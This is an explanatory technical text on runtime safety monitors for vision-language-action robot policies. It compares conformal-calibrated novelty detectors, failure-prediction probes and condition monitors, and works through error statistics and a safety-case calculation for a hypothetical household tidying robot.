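### Setting the threshold

A distance of 40 is hard to interpret without a threshold above which an input counts as unfamiliar. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

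The maker first records n normal runs that were not part of the training data. For each run, it keeps the highest score reached at any moment, because a single high score is enough to stop the robot. It sorts the n values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold. Here α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 96th value. With 20 runs, it is the 20th, which is the highest. With fewer than 19 runs, the position is past the end of the list, so no finite threshold can offer a 5% guarantee.

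If the next normal run resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks above the threshold is therefore at most (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1), which is never more than α. With 20 recorded runs, this upper limit is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

The argument depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the runs, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution satisfy it, but runs from different seasons may not. If the maker records all its calibration runs in June and the robot works through December, normal runs may score higher than they did in calibration, and the false alarm rate may exceed 5%.

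Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the maker might have recorded. Farid, Snyder and colleagues point out in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) that the guarantee does not generally hold with high probability for the particular set a maker has. With 20 independent runs and α = 5%, the threshold's true false alarm rate has about a one in eight chance of being above 10%.

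The guarantee limits only false alarms on normal runs, not missed failures. A detector that ignored the camera and produced random numbers would pass the same calibration, raise an alarm in at most about 5% of normal runs, and miss at least about 95% of failures. How well a detector catches failures depends on how well its score separates bad runs from good ones, and the maker can only find that out by testing.

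The rate also applies to each run. If the tidying robot picks up 60 objects a day and each pickup counts as a run, a 5% rate allows three unnecessary stops a day.

### VLA-FAIL on real robots

VLA-FAIL combines the feature distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree. π0.5, one of the VLAs tested, usually plans 20 actions, carries out the first ten, and then makes a new plan. The last ten actions of the old plan therefore cover the same moments as the first ten of the new one. If the two plans keep putting the gripper in very different places, the policy is probably failing. The check divides the disagreement by the amount of movement planned, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. Strictly speaking, this check is a failure predictor, since it examines the policy's outputs without comparing them with the training data. The monitor raises an alarm when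 either score passes its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on six real tasks. Blocks and Stack T needed high precision, Kitchen and Drawer had many stages, Mixer required the robot to follow a verbal instruction, and the demonstrations for Cups showed more than one way to do the task. They ran each policy roughly 80 times, in both familiar and unfamiliar set-ups. The monitor added 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's planning time of 136 milliseconds and 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77.

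The team compared detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a failure, and recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the six tasks, the feature distance scored 0.91 with X-VLA and 0.72 with π0.5, and the combination scored 0.94 and 0.77. The consistency check alone matched the combination with X-VLA and beat it with π0.5, at 0.83. The novelty detector helped mainly by often giving the alarm earlier.

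These scores probably overstate how well novelty detection works. Most runs in unfamiliar set-ups failed, so novelty and failure largely coincided. A home where many unfamiliar things are harmless would be a harder test.

The results varied much more with actual thresholds. The team calibrated each threshold at 5% on 20 successful runs. The table shows the share of failures detected.

| Task | X-VLA, feature distance | X-VLA, both checks | π0.5, feature distance | π0.5, both checks |
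|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 7% | 52% | 3% | 82% |
| Drawer | 96% | 96% | 61% | 69% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| Stack T | 87% | 89% | 53% | 66% |
| Mixer | 89% | 92% | 24% | 33% |

The table omits Cups because the paper gives identical figures for both models on that task, which looks like a copying error.

Seligmann and colleagues blame the lowest figures on outliers among the calibration runs. With 20 runs and a 5% target, the ranking rule sets the threshold at the highest score, so one odd but successful run can push it above the scores of nearly all the failures. A 10% target would have used the second-highest score. More calibration runs would also help, but would take more time on the robot.

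The combination's false alarm rate also varied, from zero on several tasks to 33% of successful runs for π0.5 on Drawer. Two checks, each calibrated at 5%, should together stay below 10% on average. A small calibration set can lead to a higher rate, but one as high as 33% should be rare.

Some failures escape both checks. A robot may stop confidently before the job is done, or ignore the instruction and smoothly do something else. Its features then look ordinary and its plans agree with one another. Similarly, in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, policies told to fetch the tomato sauce kept fetching the soup. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the monitor alone where people could be hurt.

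### What a detector covers without a list

The main advantage of novelty detection is that nobody has to foresee the conditions. The tidying robot's maker never listed folding chairs or helium balloons, and the robot has no sensor for either. It can still stop if one of them pushes the features far enough from their usual pattern. This doesn't establish how often the detector will catch objects nobody imagined, since some of them can produce ordinary scores.

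People's choices still affect what the detector can find. On the drone, experts selected the four properties, and only one of them responded to the tape. With internal features, the maker chooses a layer, and training has already determined which aspects of a scene affect it. This takes far fewer choices than listing every household condition, but a bad choice can be harder to notice than a missing line in a specification.

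Supporters also argue that camera images contain more information than any list of conditions can cover. The drone's network receives images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, which written conditions reduce to a few facts, such as the light level or the number of people. The image of the black sock on a dark carpet with a shadow across it meets every written condition but is still unusual. A detector that works on the image or its features at least has access to the information that makes it unusual.

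The third argument is that a novelty detector can reveal gaps in the training data inside the declared domain. Suppose the maker declares the robot for 100 to 1,000 lux but records nearly all its demonstrations by day, with only a handful below 200 lux. In a lamplit room at 120 lux, the condition monitor correctly reports that every limit is satisfied. A novelty detector can flag the room because so few demonstrations were recorded in such dim light. Hodge and colleagues describe this gap between the declared domain and the model's coverage.

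Such alarms are useful before the robot goes on sale. Hodge and colleagues recommend running detectors during development to find areas with little data, so that the maker can collect more there or narrow the declared domain. A condition monitor can't find these gaps, because it compares the room with the conditions the maker intended, not with the data the maker collected.

Fitting the statistics for VLA-FAIL requires the data used to fine-tune the policy for its task, which a company selling the policy may not share with buyers. The statistics also exclude the much larger dataset from earlier training, so something the model learned from that data could still count as unfamiliar.

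### Alarms about harmless things

Suppose the tidying robot was trained only in homes with white ceilings and then works in a flat with a black one. The ceiling fills the top third of its main camera image, so the image is darker and the features may shift. The detector raises an alarm on every run, even though the robot still picks up every sock.

The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to runs under a black ceiling, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The maker could add some of them to the calibration set, but their high scores would raise the threshold everywhere, and the robot would then be less likely to stop in white-ceilinged homes when something was wrong. Adding black ceilings to the training data would work better, but it requires collecting new demonstrations, and other homes may have ceilings that the data still lacks, such as ones with wooden beams.

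How much a visual change harms a robot's performance can differ greatly from how striking the change looks to a person. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated arm learned to push an object across a table. Changing the object from black to red lowered the arm's success rate from 78% to 73%, within the margin of error, but changing the table from white to yellow lowered it to zero. This is a fairly easy case for novelty detection. The table covers far more of the image than the object, so a score based on the whole image would probably have ranked the two changes correctly.

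*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a detector that reacted to a colour change that did not affect part of a robot's task. The robot learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block into a bowl, while the colours of the table and bowl varied between environments. A conformal test for broken exchangeability spiked soon after a mild change in these colours. The change did not affect the network that chose where to grasp, because the block was always red. However, the policy as a whole did much worse in the test environments, so the alarm was not simply false.

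The same change can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a household policy that succeeded in 74% of runs under ordinary conditions. The strongest blur lowered its success rate by 70 to 80 percentage points on all four tasks. Changes in lighting had almost no effect on average, but only because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. A maker that relied on the average would miss the tasks on which new lighting made the robot less reliable.

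Defenders of novelty detection can reply that an alarm under the black ceiling is still informative. Hodge and colleagues agree that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, but a safety case cannot guarantee good behaviour in conditions it never considered. On this view, the detector has correctly found a situation where nobody has evidence either way. This argument is reasonable for an air taxi, where a pilot can take over, but less persuasive for a household robot that its owner has to restart 60 times a day after repainting the living room.

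### Detectors that ignore harmless changes

A *task-aware* detector is meant to raise an alarm only when a change affects the robot's work. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes one. It gives each run a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it does not. New surroundings count as out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in the training environments. If the robot works equally well under black ceilings, rooms with black ceilings are in distribution by definition, however different they look.

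The method first trains the policy in a way that yields an upper bound on its expected cost in surroundings like those of training. With a chosen confidence of 1 − δ, the cost is at most

C̄ = C_S + √R, where R = (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / (2m)

C_S is the average cost over the m training environments, and D measures how far training moved the policy from its starting point. Suppose the robot failed in 8% of 1,000 training environments, D is 10 and δ is 1%. Then √R is about 0.12, so the bound is about 20%.

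The robot then starts work and records its costs. Suppose it fails five of its first eight pick-ups in a new home. If its true failure rate were 20%, it would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so the home probably differs from the training distribution in a way that hurts performance. The method uses an upper bound on this probability, which also works for costs between 0 and 1. A similar test can establish that the new surroundings are no worse than the old ones. The method therefore has guarantees on both kinds of error, whereas conformal calibration limits only false alarms.

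The team tested the method in simulation and on hardware, with a robot arm that grasped unfamiliar objects and a drone that avoided obstacles in wind and clutter. It detected harmful changes within a few trials.

The test's main weakness is that the robot has to fail several times before the test raises an alarm. That is tolerable when the robot drops socks, but useless when the failure is a collision with a child. The robot must also be able to measure its own success, and the bound requires a special training procedure that the makers of large VLAs don't normally follow. The test evaluates a whole set of surroundings, so it would not flag one strange object in an otherwise familiar home.

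Other methods are designed to separate harmful from harmless novelty before anything goes wrong. Hodge and colleagues describe work by McAllister and others that predicts task-relevant quantities from the image and measures how uncertain those predictions are. A black ceiling would then raise the score only if it increased the uncertainty of one of those predictions, such as whether the robot was about to hit an obstacle.

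*Deceptive Risk Minimization* changes the policy instead. It trains the network to do the task while rewarding features in which a shift detector can find no difference between environments. In the block experiment, the detector no longer reacted to the new colours, and the policy performed much better with them. However, this training may also hide a difference that matters in deployment but didn't matter in training.

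A policy that has learned to disregard ceilings may still have features that depend on them, so a detector based on those features may not be task-aware. According to Seligmann and colleagues, the features just before the last layer contain leftover information from the whole network, which the last layer learns to discard. A black ceiling could therefore change the features a good deal without changing the robot's movements at all. To tell harmless changes from harmful ones before a failure, a detector needs some evidence of which changes lead to failure. Training it on recorded successes and failures is one way to provide that evidence.

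## The case for predicting the model's errors

Supporters of failure prediction regard the declared domain and the training distribution as stand-ins for what matters. The tidying robot's owner wants it to put things away without breaking them, whether or not the room meets the declared conditions or resembles the training homes. On this view, a monitor should estimate whether the robot's policy will be wrong on the current input, and engineers should judge every monitor by how many of the policy's errors it catches.

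### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gave this argument a formal version. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, f the model, and Ω(x) the right output for input x. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which the model is right:

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor gives 0 for every x in D_f and 1, meaning an alarm, for every other x.

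Each model has its own scope. Two networks trained on the same photographs have the same training distribution but make different mistakes, so a perfect monitor for one would not be perfect for the other. Retraining a network, even on the same data, can also change its scope.

The definition suits a model that gives each image one label. A robot can pick up a mug in many acceptable ways, so for a policy the condition becomes f(x) ∈ A(x), where A(x) is the set of acceptable movements. Nobody can write out A(x), and a bad grip may look fine until the mug falls seconds later. Researchers therefore often label a whole run as a success or a failure, and their predictors estimate whether the current run will fail.

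Model scope also avoids the need to decide where novelty begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Anyone testing a novelty detector on these photographs has to decide at which step they stop being familiar, and the answer isn't clear. It is much easier to check whether the network labelled each photograph correctly.

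### Familiar inputs and right outputs

Familiarity and correctness combine into four cases.

| | The policy is right | The policy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The robot picks up a sock in an ordinary room. A novelty detector correctly raises no alarm. | The robot grips an ordinary mug badly. A novelty detector misses the failure. |
| Unfamiliar input | The robot works normally under a black ceiling. A novelty detector raises a false alarm. | The robot knocks over a folding chair. A novelty detector correctly raises an alarm. |

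A perfect failure predictor would raise an alarm in both cases on the right and neither on the left.

Simulated robots often fail in ordinary conditions and succeed in changed ones. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that a small VLA failed in 12% to 26% of runs in ordinary conditions, depending on the set of tasks. With recoloured walls it failed in 13% to 27% of runs, but the team had chosen that change because it did little harm.

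In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran another VLA, OpenVLA, 1,400 times under seven kinds of change, and 751 runs succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with rearranged objects to 77.5% with a moved camera. Their novelty detector flagged 1,184 runs at the start, and 51% of those failed, compared with 21% of the 216 it did not flag. Novelty helped predict failure, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would have abandoned about as many successful runs as failed ones.

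### A perfect novelty detector that misses errors

Guérin and colleagues measured the mismatch on image classifiers, using three standard datasets. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. They paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed things the network had no label for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 tests.

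In their main experiment, the team knew which images were unfamiliar, so it simulated a perfect novelty detector that flagged only those images and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. Some tests used unfamiliar images of things the network had no label for. The network was always wrong about these images, which favours novelty detection, yet the detector still caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It missed more with altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly. An engineer who looked only at the detector's perfect novelty score would have overestimated the system's safety.

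These shares depend on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a network mislabels 5% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect novelty detector catches 95% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, which may be closer to what a robot sees in a settled home, the detector catches 17%, because most errors are on familiar images.

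The team also compared six real monitors and got different results when it scored them on errors instead of novelty. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the features of the training images and flags anything outside it, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out on novelty. A maker who chose a monitor by its novelty score could therefore pick the wrong one.

Leaving out the training images that the network itself mislabels raised this monitor's average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. There are few such images, 127 out of 50,000 in one case, but they often have odd features that stretch the box.

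The study used still images and no robots. Novelty also still matters, because a monitor may catch errors well under one kind of unfamiliar input and badly under another, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They recommend testing a monitor on every kind that a safety analysis identifies, while still scoring it on how well it catches the model's errors.

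### Training a probe on successes and failures

The monitors in that study are trained only on the model's training data. Several failure predictors for VLAs are also trained on recorded failures. They usually use a *probe*, a small network that takes the policy's internal activations as input.

The maker first runs the policy many times, saves its activations at each step, and labels each run as a success or a failure. The activations at one step form a list of numbers h. The simplest probe turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

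s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts both so that the score is close to 1 in failed runs and close to 0 in successful ones, and leaves the policy unchanged. A novelty detector gives a high score to any unusual activations, but a probe can learn to ignore those caused by a black ceiling if the recordings include successful runs under one.

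Labelling a whole run as a failure can mislabel its early steps, because a robot that drops a mug after ten seconds may have done nothing wrong for the first nine. SAFE, a 2025 probe that several later probes build on, treats every step of a failed run as a failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this teaches the probe to confuse normal behaviour with failure. They went through recordings frame by frame and marked steps as failures only after the robot had clearly gone wrong.

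Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice for their probe, VLA-TuG, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They label every step up to the first visible mistake as a failure and discard the steps after it. A probe that learns from pictures of a mug already on the floor may recognise accidents without being able to predict them. On their largest set of simulated tasks, the other labelling methods reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. The two choices suit different aims, since Ma and colleagues wanted to identify when a failure begins and Podolinsky and colleagues wanted a warning beforehand.

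At each planning step, VLA-TuG averages the activations for two cameras and the instruction into 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, turns the sequence into a score. This adds 0.12 milliseconds to a planning time of 54 milliseconds. The tests covered two VLAs on 228 simulated tasks and one of them on eight real tasks. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, labeled the time and type of each failure from the videos, for about one cent per failed run.

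### Limiting misses as well as false alarms

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from successful runs and limits only false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues use Learn-then-Test, which also needs failed runs but limits both false alarms and missed or late detections. The maker chooses a maximum false alarm rate α and a minimum early detection rate β, the share of failures that the monitor must flag by the first visible mistake.

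The method tests many thresholds on the calibration runs. For each one, it calculates how likely such good results would be if the threshold actually violated one of the targets, and it accepts the threshold only if this probability is very small. The guarantee is

P(FPR(h) ≤ α and TPR(h) ≥ β for every accepted threshold h) ≥ 1 − δ

where FPR is the false alarm rate, TPR the early detection rate, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, 10% in these experiments.

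Suppose α is 20% and the maker has 80 successful calibration runs. A threshold with an actual false alarm rate of 20% has a 0.18% chance of flagging six or fewer of those runs, and a 0.53% chance of flagging seven or fewer. The team's settings require this probability to be at most 0.25%, so a threshold can pass only if it flags at most six runs, or 7.5%. If no threshold meets both targets, the method returns none, and the maker knows before deployment that the predictor isn't good enough.

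### VLA-TuG on unseen tasks

The team trained and calibrated VLA-TuG 14 times on simulated tasks, holding out some tasks each time. On new runs of the training tasks, VLA-TuG met both targets whenever Learn-then-Test accepted a threshold. When the team calibrated it with either of two conformal methods instead, it stayed within the false alarm limit in 50% to 79% of trials.

The guarantee doesn't extend to unseen tasks, because their runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The table shows how often the targets were still met on those tasks. The Learn-then-Test figures cover only the trials in which it accepted a threshold, while the conformal methods always set one.

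| False alarm limit | Early detection target | Trials with a threshold | False alarm limit held | Early detection target held | False alarm limit held, two conformal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none possible | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% and 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% and 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% and 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% and 7% |
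| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% and 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% and 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% and 0% |

The percentages are rough because some trials shared the same unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test's lead over the conformal methods is also smaller than it looks. On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test with a 20% limit gave 15.5% false alarms and caught 37% of failures early, while the simpler conformal method with a 10% limit gave 15.6% false alarms and caught 35% early. A maker could therefore get similar results by choosing a stricter conformal limit. Learn-then-Test adds a built-in safety margin, a target for early detection, and a check that prevents setting a threshold when the evidence is too weak.

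Even when the targets hold, they may be too loose for a home. About 58% of the runs in this benchmark failed, but suppose the tidying robot makes 60 pick-ups a day and fails at only three of them. A monitor that only just met a 20% false alarm limit and a 35% early detection target would stop the robot unnecessarily about 11 times a day and give early warning of about one failure.

The team also compared detectors without choosing a threshold, by averaging the early detection rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20. When the team held out a whole type of skill in simulation, such as pushing buttons, VLA-TuG scored 68 on tasks it had learned from and 39 on unseen ones, while the better version of SAFE scored 30 on the unseen tasks. On the real arm, VLA-TuG scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on unseen ones, where SAFE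 scored 25. VLA-TuG's advantage on unseen simulated skills is substantial, but on unseen real tasks it did little better than random alarms.

### Adding deliberate changes to the recordings

If a probe weakens under conditions missing from its recordings, the maker can add more varied recordings. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with *contrast sets*, runs in which they changed the scene or the instruction but not the task. For example, they added irrelevant objects or reworded "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They ran the policy again under each change and used the new runs to train a SAFE probe and set its threshold. The test runs included further changes, such as new lighting and new starting positions for the arm.

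They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), averaged over nine calibration settings.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The contrast sets raised F1 in all four settings, but on the real arm with π0, a monitor that flagged every run would have scored higher. F1 does not reward correctly leaving successful runs unflagged, so a monitor that always raises an alarm can score well when most runs fail. A second measure, which gives such a monitor a score of zero, also improved in every setting, and the gain was statistically significant in three.

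Changing both scene and wording worked better than changing either alone. With OpenVLA, the best F1 score rose from 0.92 with visual changes alone to 0.96 with both. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse under changes outside the contrast sets, and that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee. Somebody therefore has to anticipate the likely changes, much as whoever declares an operating domain has to anticipate the conditions.

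### Replies from the other two positions

Supporters of novelty detection point to the burden of collecting failed runs. VLA-TuG used 92 to 120 failed runs for calibration alone in each simulated trial. Its calibration sets for the real arm contained only 12 to 14 successful runs, too few for Learn-then-Test to be useful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a work on an earlier monitor, concludes that guaranteeing detection would require both successful and failed runs. VLA-FAIL can be set up without any failed runs.

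Simulation can reduce the need for real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely on simulated runs and calibrated it on real ones, and it outperformed a probe that used only their smaller set of real runs. But the worst accidents are rare, and researchers won't stage one, such as an arm hitting a child, to record it. Defenders of failure prediction can reply that developers of novelty detectors also need failures, at least to find out how many their detectors miss.

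Supporters of condition monitors can object that most of these experiments label a run a success if the robot completes the task. None of VLA-TuG's nine named failure types, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, involves a person. If a tidying robot put a sock away but brushed past a toddler, the run would be labeled a success, and a probe trained on it would learn to predict no failure. A rule against operating with children in the room applies whether or not the robot completes the task.

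Failure predictors can also degrade when conditions change. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe on OpenVLA runs in which a black rectangle hid part of the image. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a step just before a failure above an earlier one, was 0.97 with the rectangle but 0.69 when the image shifted about instead, with the same tasks and starting positions. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe also gave 3.3 warnings per run in ordinary conditions. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 ordinary runs. The threshold also allowed 5% of individual steps to exceed it, so warnings add up over a long run.

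A plain novelty score sometimes does better than a failure predictor. Jadhav and colleagues compared the two on six sets of simulated tasks under changing conditions, using the same activations for both. The novelty score, which measured distance from earlier successful runs, ranked failures better than the fixed failure predictor on four of the six sets. Its largest lead was 0.81 to 0.70 in AUROC, here the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful run of the same task.

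A predictor of one model's errors may not work for another, because each model has its own scope. Ma and colleagues found that π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, π0-FAST to swing about and OpenVLA to stop moving. Their method distinguished failed runs from successful ones well for the first two policies on unseen tasks, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83, but scored only 0.50 to 0.56 for OpenVLA.

An update to the policy causes the same problem. Retraining VLA-TuG's probe takes about seven seconds, but the maker must first record and label new runs. Jadhav and colleagues studied 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, in which the task and the policy's weights changed together. After the change, a fixed predictor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Refitting the predictor's last layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded, raised the AUROC after the change to 0.66. But refitting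 gave no benefit in the first ten runs, and before any change it did worse than the fixed predictor, at 0.56. A novelty detector that uses the policy's features also needs refitting after an update, but a light sensor does not.

Some predictors do not use the policy's activations, so that they can work with more than one policy. *ActProbe* (2026) uses the policy's planned actions and the instruction, and it transferred from one VLA to another without retraining. *ReAP* (2026) uses camera images and planned actions, and it lost only some of its performance when applied to a new policy. New tasks remain difficult for both. ReAP only modestly outperformed other methods on them. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested ActProbe on unseen simulated tasks, it scored 14 to 30 on a measure on which random alarms score 20.

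## Which kind of monitor supports a safety case

Scores such as AUROC show which of two monitors separates failures better on a given set of runs. Whoever approves a robot for sale also needs to know which safety claim a monitor supports and how good the evidence is. A short argument for the tidying robot makes both easier to examine.

### A safety argument for the tidying robot

The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe when it picks things up in living rooms and small offices. Suppose the maker and the regulator agree that "acceptably safe" means at most one injury per 10,000 robot-years, where a robot-year is one robot working for one year. The claim's context is the declared domain (100 to 1,000 lux, hard floor or short carpet, at most two adults, no children or pets) and one version of the policy. The top claim depends on five sub-claims.

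| Sub-claim | Evidence the maker needs | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the declared domain, the robot rarely injures anyone | Test runs in a sample of homes | – |
| The robot operates only inside the declared domain | How often homes leave the domain, and how often the robot fails to detect it | Condition monitor |
| The inputs in customers' homes resemble those in the test runs | Tests with unfamiliar inputs, and comparisons between customers' homes and test homes | Novelty detector |
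| The robot stops before most of its remaining errors cause harm | Recorded failures, with the time of each alarm | Failure predictor |
| The fallback is safe | Trials of stopping, retreating and putting things down | – |

The test runs show how safe the robot is inside the declared domain, so they apply on a given evening only if the robot is still inside it. The condition monitor is meant to ensure that it is.

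A novelty detector supports a different step of the safety case, the step from test results to a customer's home. Suppose the maker tested the robot in 200 homes. A customer's home can meet every declared condition and still contain furniture or reflections that none of the 200 homes had. If the detector raises no alarm in a customer's home, the maker has some reason to expect the injury rate measured in testing to apply there.

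A failure predictor could directly support a claim about errors, and Learn-then-Test can put limits on both its misses and false alarms. But those limits apply to the kinds of failure in the recordings, which so far are mostly failed grasps and unfinished tasks. The limits therefore provide little evidence of how often the robot would stop before hurting someone.

Hodge and colleagues describe how safety engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and derive separate requirements for each learned component. For the tidying robot's people detector, the main requirement would be a maximum miss rate.

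### From missed exits to injuries

Call it an exit whenever conditions in the home leave the declared domain. For one condition, let r be the number of exits a year and m the chance that the monitor misses one. Let q be the chance that an undetected exit leads to an injury, and f the chance that the fallback injures somebody after a detected exit. The expected number of injuries a year is

r × [m × q + (1 − m) × f]

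and the maker adds up the results for all the declared conditions.

Suppose a child enters the room 50 times a year and the monitor misses 1% of these visits. Suppose also that one undetected visit in 1,000 ends in an injury, and that the fallback causes an injury once in 100,000 stops, for instance by lowering something heavy onto a child's hand. This condition alone would then cause 50 × (0.00001 + 0.0000099), or about 0.001, injuries a year, which is ten times the agreed limit.

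About half of this risk comes from the fallback, so a detector that missed a tenth as many cases would reduce the total by only 45%. To reach the limit, the maker would have to make both the detector and the fallback ten times better, and any risk of injury from another cause would still put the total over the limit.

False alarms also trigger the fallback. At three unnecessary stops a day, or about 1,100 a year, even a one-in-ten-million chance of injury per stop would use up the whole limit. Torens and colleagues make a similar point about their drone, which can usually wait or land elsewhere if it wrongly detects a person on the landing pad. The error becomes dangerous once the drone has no alternatives left.

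### Counting exits and misses

The table applies the first part of the calculation, r × m, to the tidying robot's conditions. The figures are invented, but the maker could try to measure each one.

| Exit | Exits a year | Chance of a miss | Undetected exits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light falls below 100 lux | 300 | 0.014% | 0.04 |
| Robot drives onto a deep rug | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Third adult comes in | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
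| Child comes in | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Pet comes in | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Total | 400 | | 2.1 |

Fading light causes three quarters of the exits but only about 2% of the undetected ones. When the light sensor works, the monitor detects a room at 95 lux within a second or two, so nearly all the missed fading-light exits come from a broken sensor. If the sensor breaks about once in ten years and the robot tests it every day against a lamp in the charging dock, a fault lasts half a day on average before the robot finds it, so the sensor is broken 0.014% of the time.

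Calculations like this belong to *functional safety*, the established discipline of making protective functions fail rarely enough. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the tools and processes of functional safety as well defined in existing standards. An assessor who has never worked with a VLA could still check the light sensor's figure.

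The maker has to establish the 1% figure for children through trials. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when m is just under 1%. So if a monitor detects all 300 staged visits, the maker can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of such visits. One miss in the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 visits without a miss, and showing the light sensor's 0.014% by trials alone would take about 22,000.

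The trials also have to be independent. Ten children visiting 30 times each provide much weaker evidence than 300 children visiting once each. In the extreme case, where a miss depends only on which child comes in, the maker has effectively run ten trials, and the limit is 26%.

Homes differ, so multiplying the average number of visits by the average miss rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a child comes in ten times a week in one home out of ten, and never in the others. The average is one visit a week. Rooms with children are full of toys, so the detector would miss 3% of visits in that home and 1% in the others, an average of 1.2%. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.012 missed visits a week per home, but the true figure is 0.03.

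Hodge and colleagues consider it an open challenge to estimate how often, and by how much, an AI system will depart from the conditions it was designed for. Logs from robots already in use would help estimate how often this happens, but they can't show missed detections, because a robot that fails to detect a child, for example, has nothing to log.

Somebody would have to review recordings in which no alarm sounded. If the robot works two hours a day and an undetected visit lasts ten minutes, a child is present undetected for about 5 of the robot's 43,800 working minutes a year. Reviewers would need to watch about 26,000 randomly chosen minutes for a 95% chance of seeing an undetected child, and few families would agree to the recordings. Other kinds of AI have this problem too, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) describes validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment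 as nascent.

### What 300 unfamiliar objects can show

A novelty detector's miss rate can be stated only for a specified set of novel inputs. If the maker puts 300 different folding chairs into test rooms, one at a time, and the detector flags them all, then it misses less than about 1% of folding chairs, with 95% confidence. The trial doesn't measure how often it misses helium balloons or wet floors.

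Now suppose the maker tests the detector on 300 small pets asleep on the floor, and it misses 40% of them because a curled-up hamster looks much like a rolled-up sock. Its overall miss rate is 4% if a tenth of the unfamiliar things in customers' homes are like the hamsters and the rest are like the chairs, but 36% if nine tenths are like the hamsters. To know the right mixture, the maker would need a list of the unfamiliar things the robot will meet and how often it will meet them, which is the kind of list a novelty detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

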